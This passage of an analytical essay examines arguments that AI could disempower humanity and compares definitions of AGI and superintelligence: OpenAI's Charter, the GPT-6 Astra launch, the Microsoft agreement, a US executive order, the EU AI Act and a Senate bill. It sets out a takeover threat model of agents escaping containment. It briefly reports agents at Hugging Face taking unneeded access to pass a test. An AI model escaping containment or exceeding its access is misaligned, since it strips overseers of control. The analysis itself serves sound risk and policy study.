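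An AI could also be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans overall. Dung notes that it might be able to overpower humanity if it were superior only in some strategically important domains. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another. The early computer chess champions probably had worse intuition than the best grandmasters, but they won because they could search through so many moves. Go programs that beat the best humans had flaws that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about them.

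An AI's inability to do something is therefore reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. A dangerous agent might not need to be reliable. Suppose it has a 1% chance of breaking into any given company and tries 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. No company would employ a programmer who failed 99% of the time, but an attacker can fail that often and still succeed unless the failures get it caught.

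### The argument rewritten

The usual argument is that AI will exceed human capability, that it will act without human control, and that its ends will conflict with ours. Rewriting it so that no word changes sense takes some definitions:

- "The agents" are a group of AI agents, including any copies.
- "The defenders" are the companies, governments and others who would try to stop them, with whatever tools and AI systems they have at the time.
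- To "disempower" the defenders is to leave them permanently unable to correct the agents or switch them off.
- To "contain" the agents is to stop them before they spread beyond their developer's computers.

The argument then becomes:

1. By a stated date, there will be agents that would disempower the defenders if they tried and nobody contained them.
2. If those agents tried, nobody would contain them.
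3. Those agents will try.
4. So those agents will disempower the defenders.

The conclusion follows, and the argument doesn't use the words "intelligent" or "autonomous". The premise about ability can be true of agents that are worse than people at most tasks. The premise about trying can be true whether the agents chose their goal, picked it up in training or were ordered to pursue it. If a person gave the order, the agents might keep obeying that person, so everyone else would have lost control to that person.

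One way to estimate the risk is to give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply. With 40% for ability, 50% for a failure of containment and 5% for trying, the result is 1%. If trying is 50% likely instead, the result is 10%. These illustrative numbers show how two people could agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree tenfold about the danger.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the agents will try to disempower the defenders. Containment has already failed once, at Hugging Face, but those agents weren't trying to disempower anyone. Tests of hacking and persuasion bear on the premise about ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. None of this shows that agents would try, and orthogonality shows at most that they could have a goal that called for trying.

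*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) observes that the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous relies on instrumental convergence as well as orthogonality. Müller and Cannon's two premises omit convergence, even though it is supposed to explain why an agent with a harmless goal would come into conflict with people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument.

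The agents at Hugging Face took access they found useful, but only to pass a test, and passing it didn't require making anyone permanently powerless. People who use the argument need to explain why later agents would go that much further, and those who reject it because they doubt that agents would try also need to explain why nobody would order them to.

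## Applying the questions to a company's definition and to laws

People who rewrite an argument can choose whatever definitions make it clear. But companies and legislatures have to write their definitions before they know which systems will be developed, and other people then have to apply those definitions. OpenAI's definition of AGI faced its hardest test in September 2026, when the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived.

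### The gaps in OpenAI's Charter

The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than many definitions, because it gives a kind of task and a share of it. Each phrase still leaves a choice open:

- "Highly autonomous" most naturally means operational autonomy, since the rest of the definition is about work. An accountant who has a boss but needs no supervision is autonomous in this sense. Nothing in the phrase requires a system to pay for its own electricity or choose its own goals, and "highly" sets no level.
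- "Systems" is plural, so one system for law and another for accounting might qualify together even if neither would alone.
- "Humans" could mean the typical person who does a job for a living, or the best one. Morris and colleagues match the definition to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the Charter itself gives no percentile.
- "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages.
- "Economically valuable work" doesn't exclude physical work, and cleaning an office is clearly valuable.

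Counting work by jobs or by wages can give opposite answers. Suppose an economy has 60 cashiers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 lawyers who earn $150,000. A system that outperforms every cashier and no lawyer outperforms humans at 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 23% of total wages.

In the real economy, the choice about physical work probably matters more. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A program that beat everyone at all of those jobs would fall short of "most" jobs or wages if physical work counts, but would score close to 100% if it doesn't. Counting tasks instead of jobs might push the share above half even with physical work included, because nurses also write notes and builders also prepare estimates.

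Measuring by wages also causes a problem over time. If a system does a job for almost nothing, employers will pay people less to do it, and that job's share of total wages will shrink. A system could improve every year and never reach "most", because the work it had mastered kept getting cheaper. Using the wages of a fixed year would avoid this, much as Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to 2010 technology.

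### GPT-6 Astra on four readings

OpenAI's published results for Astra come mainly from tests with answer keys. They include 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in the more generous harness. Very few people earn a living by solving problems like these, though Astra would easily qualify if that were what "work" meant.

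GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, is a closer match to the Charter's definition. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), neither the launch announcement nor the system card gave a GDPval score for Astra, though this doesn't show that Astra would do badly. It probably wouldn't, since OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a much older model, GPT-5.2, had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on this test. But that figure includes ties, which don't count as outperforming, and each GDPval task is a single assignment rather than a job that someone holds for months.

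The answer is different for longer jobs. AI systems still fail at most of the ten-hour freelance jobs that Christiano cited and at most of OpenAI's longer research tasks. Even when they succeed at the research tasks, they often need human help. Neither result is for Astra alone, and OpenAI's research is harder than most paid work. Still, a system that does acceptable work on fewer than half of its assignments can't be outperforming competent professionals at most of them, and one that often needs human help is hard to call highly autonomous.

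| Reading of the Charter | Published figures | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with answer keys | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | yes, but little paid work is like this |
| Single assignments on a computer | 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2, none for Astra | probably |
| Long assignments without help | about 40% of freelance jobs, 35% of long research tasks | no, on this evidence |
| All paid work, by wages | jobs people can do from home pay 46% of US wages | no |

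Speed would give another reading. At launch, OpenAI claimed that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to finish a job search that would take a person five hours, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. That is about 105 times as fast, but it is one task that the seller chose, and the time doesn't show whether the results were good.

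### What OpenAI did and didn't claim

At the launch briefing on 3 September, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) takes these quotations from The New Stack. Brockman also told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

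So OpenAI's president gave a personal opinion, and the company made no formal declaration. Other AI industry leaders used the term differently. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called Astra AGI, though he had also said that AGI was achieved in March, before Astra existed. The article also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made it clear in an essay that "we aren't there yet".

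News reports didn't all judge Astra by the same definition either. Constantin gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That wording comes from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, but it mentions neither work nor autonomy, so a brilliant adviser that could do nothing unsupervised might qualify. Formosa Deportiva's article quoted the Charter without the word "highly". An agent that needs approval every few minutes could arguably meet the shortened definition but not the original.

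Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Tech Trenches complains more specifically that OpenAI moved from a checkable definition to a reported profit threshold in its contract with Microsoft, and then to a personal judgement at a product launch, without ever showing that Astra met the original definition. The newsletter is right that OpenAI should have shown this if it wanted readers to believe that AGI had arrived in the Charter's sense. But it overstates how easy the Charter's definition was to check. The definition leaves open choices that determine whether Astra meets it, so OpenAI would have had to settle those first. Brockman's answer was candid about the fuzziness, but it also let the company benefit from the headline without defending any particular claim.

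### Whether the Microsoft agreement still depends on AGI

For several years the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, held rights to OpenAI's technology that were to end or change once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. As late as February 2026, the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

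They amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. Some commentators have declared the AGI clause dead, while others still write as if the term has force. The companies' own announcements, from Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026), settle most of the question:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until an expert panel verifies AGI | through 2030, with a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" |
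| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |

Declaring AGI would therefore no longer stop the payments, which run to 2030 regardless, or end Microsoft's exclusive rights, which have already ended. Directions on Microsoft (2026) also interprets the new payment terms this way. The only unclear point is whether the earlier rule on research methods still applies, because the April announcement neither repeats nor cancels it. Brockman's remark that there was no contractual trigger any more suggests that this rule has ended too. The companies haven't published the contract, so his remark is the best public evidence of this.

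The old terms show why a vague definition is awkward in a contract. Under the October 2025 deal, OpenAI would declare AGI and independent experts would verify it. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. If the payments were, say, $5 billion a year, a declaration two years early would have been worth $10 billion to OpenAI. Each side would therefore have had good reason to hire economists who favoured its reading of "most".

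### An order that calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Section 3 gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art, but the order doesn't use it in that established sense.

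That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) confirms that the order changes the name but not the range of technologies covered. The definition doesn't compare systems with humans. A spam filter counts as "Super Intelligence" because it predicts which emails are junk, and a chess program counts even if it loses to beginners.

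Section 1 of the order justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but Section 3 applies it to every AI system, however weak. Trump gave a reason similar to Section 1's, that the technology is "not artificial" and is "very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Arguments equivocate when they switch in this way from the most capable systems to all systems. Because the name covers weak systems too, someone who reads that an agency has adopted Super Intelligence learns nothing about how capable its software is. If the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence used the word in the order's sense, the prohibition would cover spam filters.

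The phrase "human-defined objectives" probably doesn't exclude the systems that worry people, those with goals nobody gave them. The statute's definition depends on what a system *can* do with objectives that humans define, so an agent that usually follows instructions would still qualify while pursuing something else. The definition would exclude only a system that couldn't work towards human objectives at all.

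The current meaning may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in Section 1. By early December, no proposal appeared to have been published. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be made public and that only Congress can change the statute. If the proposal follows Section 1 closely, it will need to be much more precise than that section, which lists capabilities such as to "amplify human ingenuity", something a pocket calculator arguably does.

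The order puts no duties on private companies. But on the day of the deadline, Trump said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The commission regulates what companies tell investors, so if it required the term, a firm that sells spam filters and a firm that sells Astra might both have to describe their products to investors as Super Intelligence.

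### The EU AI Act and a US Senate bill

The EU AI Act, the main European law on AI, treats autonomy and goals more carefully. Article 3 covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The act's introductory notes describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. This is a minimum, so the definition includes a coding agent whether its user approves every command or none, but excludes a program that only carries out a person's step-by-step commands.

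The act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", while the US statute refers to "human-defined" ones. Both texts derive from a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which used the "human-defined" wording in 2019 and replaced it in 2023. The newer wording covers systems like the coin-chasing game agent better, because nobody had written down the goal that agent picked up in training. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a goal is the system's own.

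For the most capable general-purpose models, the act adds a comparison with other models instead of humans. A model may pose "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the field advances, a model that is among the most advanced this year could become ordinary in three years without losing any ability to do harm.

In the US, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Its definition of artificial superintelligence is much closer to the language of the warnings. A system would have to meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it met them:

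1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most or all domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control, posing grave risks to humanity.

The second condition is easier to meet than its wording suggests. A system that matches humans on all tasks also matches them on most, so "or all" adds nothing. Because the condition uses the word "match", a system only as good as people could qualify, and most writers would call such a system AGI. The bill also doesn't specify which people the system should be compared with.

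The third condition makes danger part of the definition. A system that couldn't escape control wouldn't count as superintelligence under the bill, however far it surpassed people. That may suit a law about dangerous systems, but nobody could then cite the definition as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, just as Stephen Fry's conclusion didn't follow from the definition in the statement he signed.

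| Definition | Compared with | Task set | Conditions | Autonomy | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | humans, unspecified | most economically valuable work | none | high, apparently operational | none |
| OpenAI's vision page | humans, unspecified | none; "generally smarter" | none | none | none |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) and the executive order | nobody | predictions, recommendations or decisions | none | none | human-defined objectives |
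| EU AI Act, AI systems | nobody | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | none | some independence from people | explicit or implicit objectives |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | the most advanced models | general-purpose capabilities | none | none | none |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | humans, unspecified | most or all domains or tasks | long periods, open-ended environments | operational, plus possible self-modification | broad objectives, from any source |

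None of the definitions that compare AI with humans specifies which humans, how often the system may fail, or what it may cost.

### What a court or an auditor could apply

A court could easily apply the US statute, because nearly everything that people call AI meets it. The EU's definition of an AI system would cause more disputes over borderline cases, such as a simple statistical program, but judges routinely decide such cases. They would have far more trouble with the OpenAI Charter's definition or the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, because two experts could agree on every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether it met either one.

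Vague words can still work in law if somebody has the authority to decide how they apply. Courts apply "reasonable care" without a formula, and the October 2025 agreement gave its question to a panel. But the decision may not be predictable, and the panel may have to choose for everyone else whether to measure by tasks or wages.

A number doesn't always make a definition easy to apply. The $100 billion test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on in 2023 depended on the profits OpenAI's systems were able to generate. Accountants can check profits that a company has already earned, but judging whether a system is *able* to earn them requires a forecast, and accountants could disagree widely about it.

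Auditors can avoid the problem when they only have to check for a particular failure. On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies. According to Arnold & Porter, it calls for controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and for an outside auditor to assess whether those controls work. The auditor can look for break-ins in the agents' records without deciding whether the agents are superintelligent. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire these auditors by the end of 2026.

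### Vague thresholds and arbitrary ones

The main precise alternative is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ for systems that must go through a government testing programme.

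A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. An auditor with access to the developer's records could calculate this in an afternoon, and the developer could do so before spending any money.

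The drawback is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations with about 7 × 10²⁴ a year later, and the new model would fall below the European threshold. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the new model would need only 2 × 10²⁴. Training compute also leaves out the harness, which made a large difference to Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer who wants to avoid the rules can also stop training just below the threshold.

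A vague threshold is harder to dodge in this way and doesn't go out of date so quickly, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a planned model will count as superintelligence. A regulator who thinks it does may spend years proving it in court while the model is in use. Careful companies may hold back from harmless work, while bolder ones go ahead, expecting that nobody will be able to prove their models count.

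The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also combined the two approaches. The expert panel was to decide whether AGI had been reached, but until OpenAI declared AGI, a compute threshold applied to any models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI.

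How precise a threshold needs to be depends on what happens to developers who cross it. If they only have to notify a regulator and run some tests, an arbitrary number is fine, because testing a harmless model wastes only a few weeks. But a ban based on a compute limit alone would stop some harmless models and miss efficient dangerous ones, and a ban based only on a phrase like "most or all domains or tasks" would leave developers unsure what was banned until a judge ruled on it. A law could reduce both problems by using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which to stop, provided that legislators specify which results would justify stopping a model.
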